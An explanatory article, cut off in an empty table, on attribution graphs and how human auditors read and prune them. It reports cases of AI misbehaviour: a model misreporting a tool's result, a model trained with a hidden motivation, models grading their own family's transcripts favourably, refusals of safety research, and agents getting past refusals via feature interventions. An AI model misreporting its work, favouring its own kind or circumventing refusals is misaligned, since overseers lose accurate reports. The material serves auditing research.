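# Making Model Circuit Diagrams Readable for Human Auditors

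## What an attribution graph shows and how it is drawn

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model took to turn one prompt into one output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would need to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model went through the same two steps or skipped Texas because it had memorised a similar sentence during training.

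Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew the graph for this prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that the model uses two routes at once. One runs from "Dallas" to a group of internal units that respond to Texas, and from there to units that raise the probability of "Austin". The other runs directly from the Dallas units to the Austin units.

Graphs like this could be useful to an auditor, a person who examines a model to decide whether a claim about its behaviour or inner workings is true, and who may not have made the diagram. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the software, with which anyone can make graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the insides of models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs on the site when researchers from five organisations reported their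 replications of the method. Reading a graph correctly is harder than making one, and requires knowing what the boxes and arrows stand for.

### Features and the replacement model

A language model like Haiku passes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a bank of artificial neurons called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position. Individual neurons are poor units for a diagram because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things and so can't be given a sensible label. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons.

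One way around this is to use features, which are units of the model's internal activity that can often be labeled in words. Researchers find features by training a second network to imitate the model's MLPs, with a penalty that keeps most of the second network's units inactive at any moment. To label a feature, an investigator looks at the passages that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. The labels are loose. For example, in the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a Texas feature that responds to text about law and government in the state, though law has little bearing on where the capital is.

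The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which uses a cross-layer transcoder. This is a sparse network in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the original model, called the replacement model.

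On its own, the replacement model is a mediocre copy. The best version for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which left out the easier cases where the original predicted the token with high confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for every prompt. They run the original model, measure the difference between each imitated MLP output and the true one, and add that difference back as a constant. They also copy the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors (the numbers that rescale activity within each layer) and hold them fixed.

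After these corrections, the stand-in reproduces the original's activity and output exactly on that one prompt. An attribution graph depicts this "local replacement model." The corrections guarantee the exact match however good or bad the features are, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems that the stand-in works like the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare the stand-in to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts from it further away. Two systems can give the same answer to the Dallas prompt and still respond differently when someone changes their internal activity.

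### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- Input nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Feature nodes stand for active features. Each is a feature at a particular token position, so a feature that is active on two tokens appears twice.
- Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens, such as "Austin". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library that by default includes the ten likeliest tokens, or however many make up 95% of the probability if that is fewer.
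- Error nodes stand for the computation that the replacement model failed to capture, in other words the corrections. Arrows leave an error node but none enter it, so an investigator who traces a path backwards and arrives at one has to stop there.

Not every published graph has all four kinds of node. *ADAG* (2026) uses the model's own MLP neurons as nodes, so it has no transcoder errors to draw. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders, but its definition of the graph lists only input tokens, features and outputs. A transcoder always has some error, so when a transcoder graph has no error nodes, the reader should assume that the errors were left out.

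An edge is an arrow from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$. When the source is a feature, the weight of the edge is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two features, that is, how much the input to $t$ changes for each unit of activation in $s$. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a Texas feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. The edge between them then has weight 2. If the only other arrow into "say Austin" has weight −0.5, the total input is 1.5, and the feature becomes active if 1.5 is above its threshold. In general the input to a feature, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

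$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

This additivity is the construction's main appeal. Before pruning, the arrows into a node account for all of its activity in the local replacement model.

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ comes from the geometry of the two features. Feature $s$ adds a vector $d_{s,\ell}$ to the model's running state at each layer $\ell$ that it contributes to, and feature $t$ responds to activity along a direction $e_t$. Writing $J_\ell$ for the fixed linear map that carries activity from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer,

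$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^{\top} \, J_\ell \, e_t ,$$

with the sum running from the source's layer up to the last layer before the target's. The map $J_\ell$ covers every route through attention heads, as well as the route that bypasses them. One arrow in the drawing can therefore bundle a large number of physical routes through the model. It leaves out any influence that passes through another feature on the way, which appears as a path of several arrows.

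An edge with negative weight means that the source suppresses the target. Arrows only run forward through the computation, so the graph has no loops; *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) formally calls it a weighted acyclic digraph. An edge's weight depends on $a_s$, which is specific to one prompt, so the same two features can have a strong connection on the Dallas prompt and none on another. The replication by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes the graphs as "execution traces" for this reason. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it cannot directly show how the model adds two numbers in general.

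Inactive features also disappear from the graph, since the formula leaves nothing to draw when $a_s = 0$. But a feature's inactivity can help explain an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. This suppression is part of the reason the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, yet the graph omits the suppressed features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by pairing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at the features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

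### What frozen attention leaves out

Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the arithmetic linear. It also means the graph shows what information moved between token positions and what effect it had there, but not why attention moved it.

For some prompts, that omission leaves out what a reader most wants explained. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which explains only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. It doesn't show how attention picked out that word among all the others. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the label "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model settled on 1945. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this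 limitation makes their graphs essentially useless, and that they chose case studies where it matters less.

Because the graph cannot show what steers attention, a missing arrow may not mean a missing influence. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the researchers' model completes the acronym with "DAG", but in the graph the word "National" has almost no influence on that output. The researchers suspect that "National" contributes by steering attention.

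*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills in part of the gap. An attention head's score for a position depends on the product of the activity there and the activity at the position it is attending from, so the score can be split into contributions from pairs of features. The paper computes these contributions and also records how much each head contributes to each edge. In the Aunt Sally case, the important heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed those features from the "Sally" side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names.

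To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse networks that decompose the model's running state at each layer. In the resulting graphs, effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may be more local to its prompt and harder to interpret. The method also cannot yet automatically identify why a head did not attend to other positions, which can matter as much as why it attended to the one it did.

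By 2026 a reader may meet more than one kind of graph. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a version on Neuronpedia, for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, that draws attention units as triangles and ordinary features as circles. Its example is again the Dallas prompt. Clicking a triangle lists the feature pairs that made one position attend to another. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) puts attention heads in a separate viewer. If a graph has only circles, it is safest to assume that it doesn't explain why attention moved anything.

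### The explorer and the schematic

A full attribution graph is far too big to read. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues, so software first prunes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For example, a graph with 300 nodes and 30,000 edges has an average of 100 arrows going into each node and 100 coming out. A loop-free graph with 300 nodes can have at most 44,850 edges, so this one has about two thirds of all possible arrows and would be too dense to read if drawn all at once.

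What people actually look at is one of two much more selective drawings.

The graph explorer is an interactive view of the pruned graph. Hanna and colleagues describe a version with four panes that hides nearly all the detail until the user asks for it. The first pane shows the whole graph, with a slider-like control that sets how much of it to filter out. Clicking a node fills the second pane with the nodes that contribute most to it and those that receive most from it. The third pane shows the text that activates the feature and lets the user write a label. The fourth holds the nodes the user has decided to keep and the edges between them.

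Even the explorer's basic conventions vary. Ameisen and colleagues set a feature's height by its layer in the model, while Lindsey and colleagues set it by the longest path connecting the feature to the input tokens. Arrows point upwards in both, but height shows a feature's layer only in the first. Lindsey and colleagues also merge all the error nodes at a token position into one, which may therefore represent errors at many layers.

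The schematic is the small diagram that appears in a paper or report. Its boxes are supernodes, groups of features that play a similar role on the prompt, which an investigator usually forms by hand. The schematic for the Dallas prompt has the prompt at the bottom, the answer at the top, and boxes in between for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", and so on up to "say Austin". It shows a circuit, the part of the computation that someone has judged to matter for the behaviour.

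Lindsey and colleagues call the diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour a schematic accounts for, because schematics often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as the features that register that an addition problem is about mathematics. More interesting features can be left out too. On the Dallas prompt, one late feature makes "Austin" *less* likely in the very situations where it is the probable next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this feature helps regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of its exact role, and it is hard to fit into an account of how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

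Software can now do some of the grouping. The automated pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* recovered a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, which also suggests that the Texas box is not an isolated case. Someone still has to choose which boxes and arrows to show in the schematic.

This matters most when an auditor draws conclusions from a missing connection. If the explorer shows no edge between two active features, the connection was zero, fell below the pruning threshold, or worked through attention patterns. A missing arrow in the schematic can have any of these causes, or the investigator may have found the connection and left it out as uninteresting, and the auditor can't tell which from the schematic alone.

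Lindsey and colleagues warn that the explorer takes a while to learn. They estimate that a trained user can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. These are the impressions of the people who built the tool, working on prompts where it worked, so an outside auditor should probably expect to be slower.

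### Readability, and two ways to be wrong

A diagram's readability is better defined by how well people can use it to answer a stated question about the graph than by how clear it looks, which is a poor guide to whether they can use it. This performance has three measurable parts: reading accuracy, which is how often readers answer correctly from the diagram; the time they take; and calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated reader who reports 90% confidence in each of a hundred answers gets about ninety right.

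The definition has to include the question because the same drawing can help a reader answer one question and mislead them on another. With the Dallas schematic, a reader can answer "Do the Texas features raise the probability of Austin?" in seconds. But if the investigator left the direct connections out of the schematic, a careful reader who is asked "Is there any route from Dallas to Austin that avoids Texas?" will quickly and confidently give the wrong answer, no. With the explorer, the same reader might need twenty minutes and feel much less sure, but would find the direct route.

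All of this concerns mistakes in reading the graph, but the graph can also be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well the graph matches what the model does, and a better drawing does not improve it.

Making a graph easier to read can also make it less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a long chain in which Copenhagen features and Denmark features repeatedly reinforce one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this repetition, and the average path from input to output drops from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The second graph is easier to follow, but if the original model really does go back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark, the second graph omits it, and even someone who reads the graph perfectly would misunderstand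 the mechanism.

Researchers can check for this kind of error by experimenting on the model itself. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in Haiku and observed what changed. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered the activity of "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues produced the same switch in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, where the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9% and that of "Sacramento" rose to 30%.

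When an experimenter holds attention fixed and suppresses one feature, its direct effect on the next feature nearly has to match the graph, because both come from the same linear weights. Effects further along are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. The Texas step holds up well by that standard, but the interventions were strong. In Gemma, the researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. The results are good evidence that the Texas route can control the answer, but much weaker evidence of how much that route and the shortcut each normally contribute to it.

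Across prompts in general, the match is decent but far from complete. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching the first off. When they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. Long chains of reasoning in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

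Readers can see some failures in the graph itself, but they can't see that a label is wrong. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, which the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so anyone who opens it can see that this part of the computation is unexplained. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature against every possible two-digit problem. No such complete check exists for a feature with a label like "harmful request", so an auditor who reads the label correctly will repeat any mistake the labeller made.

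## The questions an auditor brings to the diagram

An auditor usually opens an attribution graph with a claim to check, such as "the model worked out the state before it named the capital". Checking the claim means breaking it into smaller questions that a person can answer by looking at boxes and arrows. Six cover most of what auditors need:

- Does a path run from A to B?
- What lies between them?
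- Which of two paths is stronger?
- What feeds this node?
- Is anything unexpected present?
- Does the graph support the sentence in the report?

A drawing that suits one of these questions can be nearly useless for another. The explorer pane that ranks a node's inputs shows at a glance what feeds that node, but someone who wants to know how the prompt connects to the output would have to click through it node by node.

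Graph-drawing researchers sorted such questions into types long before attribution graphs existed. In *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization*, Lee, Plaisant and colleagues (2006) collected tasks from food webs, friendship networks, airline routes and earlier user studies. Topology tasks concern connections, and attribute tasks concern values attached to nodes or links. Browsing tasks involve following a path or returning to an earlier node, and overview tasks involve making a quick estimate or finding patterns and outliers. They also list a few high-level tasks, such as comparing two graphs or naming a group.

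The table below sorts the auditor's questions by this scheme. The last column is a rough judgement of how far laboratory studies of graph reading have covered each question.

| Question | Example from the Dallas graph | Category in Lee and colleagues | Tested on readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a path run from A to B? | Can "Dallas" reach "say Austin" without Texas? | Topology | Yes |
| What lies between them? | Which features connect the two? | Topology, browsing | Partly: following a single path |
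| Which of two paths is stronger? | Does the Texas route outweigh the shortcut? | Topology plus link attributes | Little |
| What feeds this node? | What raises "say Austin" the most? | Topology plus link attributes | Yes, for finding neighbours |
| Is anything unexpected present? | Does any feature make "Austin" less likely? | Overview | Hardly at all |
| Does the graph support the sentence? | "The model worked out the state first" | High-level, no exact match | Hardly at all |

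### Where the standard tasks fit badly

The question "What feeds this node?" fits best. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a food web whose links record percentages of a diet, and the task is to find the American crow's main food. An auditor asks the same question about features instead of prey, but attribution graphs also have negative arrows, so the auditor must also ask what suppresses the node.

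The question about paths fits less well, because in an attribution graph the answer is almost always yes. Even after pruning, the graph is often so dense that nearly every early node can reach nearly every later one through a chain of weak connections. For the same reason, nearly everything lies "between" A and B. The auditor wants to know whether there is a path strong enough to matter, so someone has to decide how weak a path can be before it stops counting. Two people who choose different cut-offs can give opposite answers about the same graph and both be right.

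Comparing the strength of two paths is harder than it looks. Take a path from $s$ to $t$ through one feature $m$. Ignoring constant terms, an active feature's activation equals its total input $h_m$, and the arrows leaving it are proportional to that activation. The amount that $s$ contributes to $t$ through $m$ is therefore

$$\frac{A_{s \to m}}{h_m} \, A_{m \to t},$$

which is the share of $m$'s input that comes from $s$, multiplied by the arrow from $m$ to $t$. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a Texas feature has a total input of 4, of which "Dallas" supplies 3, and sends an arrow of weight 2 to "say Austin". The route carries 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. On a rival route, "Dallas" sends an arrow of weight 5 to a feature whose total input is 20, and that feature also sends an arrow of weight 2 to "say Austin". This route carries only 0.5, although its first arrow is thicker, so a reader who goes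 by thickness will choose wrongly. Negative arrows add another trap, since two suppressing arrows in a row *raise* the output.

The standard laboratory task here is finding the shortest path, which Lee and colleagues define as the one whose link weights have the smallest sum. In an attribution graph, the strongest path is the one with the largest product of shares. Experiments on shortest paths are good evidence about how well people trace lines, but they don't test how well people compare paths by their products.

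Newer task schemes don't fill the gap. In *Visualization Tasks for Unlabelled Graphs*, Oddo, Smith and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 papers and described each task by its scope, the reader's action and the target, for example "compare two subgraphs". That format is useful for phrasing audit questions. But they deliberately restricted themselves to graphs without meaningful labels, which rules out direction, sign and weight, all of which an auditor needs.

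The report's sentence "The model worked out the state first" implies that a route of some strength runs through the Texas features, that those features really stand for Texas, and that the model needed them. The graph gives direct evidence only about the route. A sentence can also match the graph and misdescribe the model. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Other researchers have evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition don't recover this structure. They contain features that resemble entries in a lookup table, each for a different combination of inputs. An auditor who wrote "the model adds by lookup" would be describing the graph correctly, even if the model adds by something like trigonometry.

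### The search for something unexpected

In 2006, Lee and colleagues noted that only a few graph visualization systems had been tested with real users. In the studies they cite, people scanned lists, followed paths, or looked for clusters and bridges (links whose removal splits the graph). Research has grown a great deal since, but it has favoured tasks with short answers that an experimenter can mark. In *GuidelineExplorer*, Guckes, Eisenhardt and colleagues (2024) organised published design advice by task, and they mention studies of high-level tasks only as possible future work. They also argue that a guideline cannot be separated from the tasks on which researchers tested it. If that is right, advice from path-finding experiments gives little guidance on how to draw a graph for someone looking for surprises.

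One practical reason for the gap is that, as Lee and colleagues point out, finding anomalies has no ground-truth answer that is easy to compare with what a user reports. The task may also not be fixed in advance. Kerracher, Kennedy and Chalmers, who catalogued tasks for graphs that change over time, note that the questions in exploratory analysis are not always known at the start.

This is the most serious omission in the literature for auditing, because surprises are much of the reason to make a graph. An investigator who already suspects a mechanism can test for it with less effort in other ways. Lindsey and colleagues recommend attribution graphs for generating hypotheses when the mechanism is hard to guess, and the replications found some odd mechanisms. Researchers at the company Goodfire studied how GPT-2, a small older model, picks a number above 11 to complete the prompt "The war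 lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Along with sensible features, they found one that promotes even numbers when the input year is odd, which seems irrelevant to the task.

But some surprises in a diagram don't reflect what the model does. When a model looks for a rhyme for "bent", its graph contains features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model combines these rough rules or whether the transcoder has split one feature into several. A fair test of this kind of reading would therefore have to count false alarms as well as misses, so the experimenter would need to plant the anomaly.

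### Graphs in real investigations

The clearest published case comes from Anthropic's 2026 system card, or safety and capability report, for Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one episode, investigators rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. In an initial look at the model's features, the investigators found some related to bugs and deception, so they asked whether the model was misreporting with intent to deceive.

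An attribution graph pointed to a more ordinary explanation, in which two paths competed to set the answer. One started from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The other path, which determined the answer, started from an "ends in 91" feature on the user's question, where the model had already computed the answer before calling the tool. The graph was useful because the dispute was about what fed the output and which path was stronger.

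The graph of the answer didn't show how the model represented its false report afterward. Features for deception and mistakes became active on the tokens that followed it. The investigators also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe internal activity in words, and on the token after "491" it described a deceptive response. When they had the model write the user's next message, it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model had not inserted the number to deceive, but then registered its own report as misleading.

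The conclusion about intent is plausible, but an outsider can't fully check it. It depends partly on the absence of deception features along the route to the answer. The system card prints only a schematic, and pruning or the investigators' own choices could have removed such features from it. Anthropic also doesn't describe suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model would then report 492.

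It is also unclear how much the graph contributed to the discovery. According to the system card, the graph revealed the explanation and the text descriptions came afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same episode in the opposite order, with text descriptions suggesting that the model was reusing an earlier answer and the graph then corroborating this. Both uses of a graph are valuable, but it is much easier to confirm a short hypothesis with a diagram than to find one among hundreds of nodes.

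Graphs do not seem to have become routine in this work. In neighbouring case studies in the Opus 4.6 card, including one on unprompted switches into Russian and one on refusals to help with safety research, the investigators relied on individual features and text descriptions. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, lists the tools that recur in its internal investigations, and attribution graphs are not among them. The closest tool calculates which features contributed most to an output. With it, an auditor can answer "what feeds this node?" only for the output, not for anything in between.

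Outside system cards, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses a graph to analyze a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refuses, then complies, and finally produces degenerate, repetitive text. To keep the graph small, the method averages activity over each turn instead of treating every token separately. The researchers traced the strongest edges back from the final output by hand and found a route from features for AI safety, nuclear weapons and domination, through a feature for adversarial prompts, to the degenerate text. When they repeated this with ordinary per-token features combined by turn, the set had no feature for adversarial prompts, and the route led back to "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

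So the answer to "what lies between?" depended on which features were available. The first explanation is easier to believe, but its coherence is weak evidence that it is true. If the researchers had seen only the second graph, they might have reported a strange mechanism or, more likely, given up on the prompt.

### Letting software read the graph

Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Circuit Oracle* that turning one graph into a finding relevant to safety takes experts hours of manual work. Their system gives this work to a group of software agents, which answer a plain-language question by following the graph's edges over several steps. One of their example questions is "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on it. For example, a classifier meant to recognise a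 person's job might rely on pronouns.

The agents are off-the-shelf models with no extra training. For each type of task, the researchers write a "skill", which is a set of plain-language instructions, and supply suitable tools, such as one that turns a feature up or down in the model. They tested the system on three tasks:

- finding spurious features in the circuits behind probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity;
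- extracting hidden knowledge from models fine-tuned to keep a word secret;
- getting past a model's refusals by intervening on its features.

On all three tasks, the system matched or beat specialized methods that did not use the graph. This is encouraging for a general-purpose tool, but the results don't measure how accurately it read the graphs. The system was compared with other methods, not with people reading the same graphs, and an agent could guess a secret word from the feature labels without following a single edge correctly.

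Auditors have the most reason to leave questions about paths to software. Von Landesberger, Kuijper and colleagues observe in *Visual Analysis of Large Graphs* that as a graph grows, people become very slow at finding neighbours, checking whether one node can reach another and finding shortest paths. A short program can do any of these exactly, and it can also add up the contributions of every route between two nodes, which nobody can do by eye. There is therefore little reason to design a diagram around these tasks.

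It matters, however, whether the software computes the answer or a language model estimates it. In a telecommunications test reported in *C-RE-ACT* (2026), a small language model (8 billion parameters) attached to a network trained to encode graphs answered questions about causal diagrams of network faults. It got 97.8% of questions about interfaces and components right, but it correctly counted the metrics reachable from a given starting set for only 69.6% of the graphs. It scored 76.8% on whether every connected metric was also reachable, which depends on the direction of the arrows. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 69.6% on that question. Frontier models of 2026 would presumably do better, but the researchers computed the correct answers by running an algorithm on the graph, and an agent can do the same.

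A language model can also help search for surprises, as in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, where a model acts as a judge and scores each graph on several criteria. A graph scores highly if, for example, a surprising concept that is absent from the prompt clearly contributes to the output, or if the main groups of features are more abstract than the words of the prompt. An auditor could use these scores to choose a few graphs to open out of thousands. But the judge looks for the types of surprise described in its instructions, and it relies on the names of the groups, so a mislabelled group can hide a surprise or create a false one.

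A human still has to check the steps where software can make mistakes that don't show in its answer. The agent should provide the path it relied on, with weights, so that a program can confirm that the path exists and is strong enough to matter. The auditor should then read the text that activates the two or three features on which the conclusion depends, rather than trusting their labels. The auditor should also check for error nodes, which Lindsey and colleagues report are so common in many graphs that they block the important circuits. An agent that stops at an error node may report the part it could trace as if it were the whole circuit. Finally, the auditor should intervene on the original model and compare the result with the wording of the claim.

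An agent may be biased when it audits a model from its own family. Anthropic tested a version of this for the Opus 4.6 card by asking models to grade transcripts for safe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably more favourable grades when told that Claude had written the transcript. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The test did not involve reading graphs, but the same check would be easy to run on agents that read them.

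### Text in place of a diagram

An auditor may be able to answer some questions without a graph. Anthropic concedes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" and need trained researchers to interpret them. Its alternative is to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary prose.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. The first takes a vector of internal activity $h$ from one layer at one token and writes a short text about it. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Writing $\mathrm{AV}$ for the first and $\mathrm{AR}$ for the second, training minimises the average of

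$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert^2 .$$

The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recover 60–80% of the variance in the activity. The formula doesn't reward text for being true or even readable, so to get readable text, the researchers start both copies on summaries of ordinary passages and penalise drift during training.

These descriptions are well suited to searching for something unexpected. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

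Anthropic also ran a test with a known answer. It trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motivation and had auditing agents look for it without access to the training data. Agents with the text descriptions succeeded 12–15% of the time, and agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. That is a large relative gain, but agents with the descriptions still failed in most attempts. Since the auditors were software, we can't infer from this result how well people would do with either kind of evidence.

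The descriptions also regularly include false details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check a claim about the prompt by rereading it, but has no such check for a claim about what the model was thinking. Fluent prose probably makes that kind of claim easier to believe than a box labelled "Texas".

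The descriptions are a poor substitute when the question is about paths. Each covers a single point in the computation, so a reader can learn that "Texas" was present at one token and "Austin" at another, but not whether one led to the other. Researchers can test a link by editing a description, converting the edited text back into activity and adding the difference to the model. They did this for a couplet that Opus 4.6 was going to end with "rabbit". Replacing the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description worked about half the time.

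The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens of text for every vector it describes. Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript, so an auditor has to choose in advance which tokens to examine.

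## Pruning the graph and recording what was removed

An auditor with a question about paths still needs a graph, but software will have removed most of it before the auditor sees it. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They report that the smaller graph explains only about 20% less of the model's behaviour. That figure is a score computed from the graph itself, so its meaning depends on how the algorithm measures influence.

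### How the algorithm decides what to keep

The algorithm adds up each node's influence over every path to the output, because deleting the nodes with the weakest direct arrows to the output would remove features that act mainly through other features.

It starts by replacing each edge weight with its absolute value and dividing by the total for all arrows into the same node:

$$\hat{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{u} |A_{u \to t}|}.$$

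The weights of the arrows into each node now sum to 1, and $\hat{A}_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. Because of the absolute values, a feature that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Adding the paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on gives

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I,$$

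where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because the graph has no loops. If the graph has several candidate outputs, the algorithm weights each output $o$ by its probability $p_o$, so the influence of node $s$ is

$$\phi_s = \sum_{o} p_o \, B_{os}.$$

With a single output, this is like a walk that starts at the output and steps backwards, following each incoming arrow with a probability equal to its share. A node's influence is the chance that the walk passes through it.

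The algorithm then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones as long as their combined influence stays within a threshold, by default 80% of the total. Next, it recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes and scores each edge as $\hat{A}_{ts}\,\phi_t$, the share it supplies to its target multiplied by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score of the remaining edges.

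In an invented example, the output "Austin" receives an arrow of weight 6 from a "say Austin" feature, 2 from a Texas feature and −2 from an error node. "Say Austin" receives 3 from Texas and 1 from a "capital" feature. Texas gets all of its input from the word "Dallas", and the "capital" feature gets all of its input from the word "capital". By absolute weight, Texas supplies 20% of the output's input directly. It also supplies 75% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 60% of the output's input. The influence of Texas on the output is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65.

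| Node | Influence | Running share of the total | Kept at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 0.65 | 27% | Yes |
| "Dallas" (token) | 0.65 | 54% | Yes |
| "Say Austin" feature | 0.60 | 79% | Yes |
| Error node | 0.20 | 88% | No |
| "Capital" feature | 0.15 | 94% | No |
| "capital" (token) | 0.15 | 100% | No |

The pruned drawing runs from "Dallas" to Texas to "say Austin" to the answer, with another arrow directly from Texas to the answer. Pruning removed the branch that starts from the word "capital" and the only sign that a fifth of the output's input is unexplained, so the drawing looks like a complete explanation when it is not.

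The influences in the table add up to 2.4 because each path counts once for every node on it, so a threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean that the drawing explains 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues say that this reading is only very roughly right, and that they chose the thresholds by hand to keep graphs to a manageable size. Thresholds vary between tools. In Hanna and colleagues' usage example for their library, the node threshold is also 0.8 but the edge threshold is 0.95.

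The ranking has some experimental support. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than the weight of its direct arrow to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

On long prompts, some nodes never enter the graph. To save computation, the software can start from the output and work backwards through only the most influential nodes it has found so far, until it reaches a set number of nodes. It treats everything it hasn't explored as error. A feature may therefore be missing because the software never examined it, in which case moving the explorer's slider won't reveal it.

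### What a threshold does to a drawing

Ameisen and colleagues published graphs of one acronym prompt at four node thresholds. Completeness, defined two parts later, is roughly the share of the nodes' input that the graph accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
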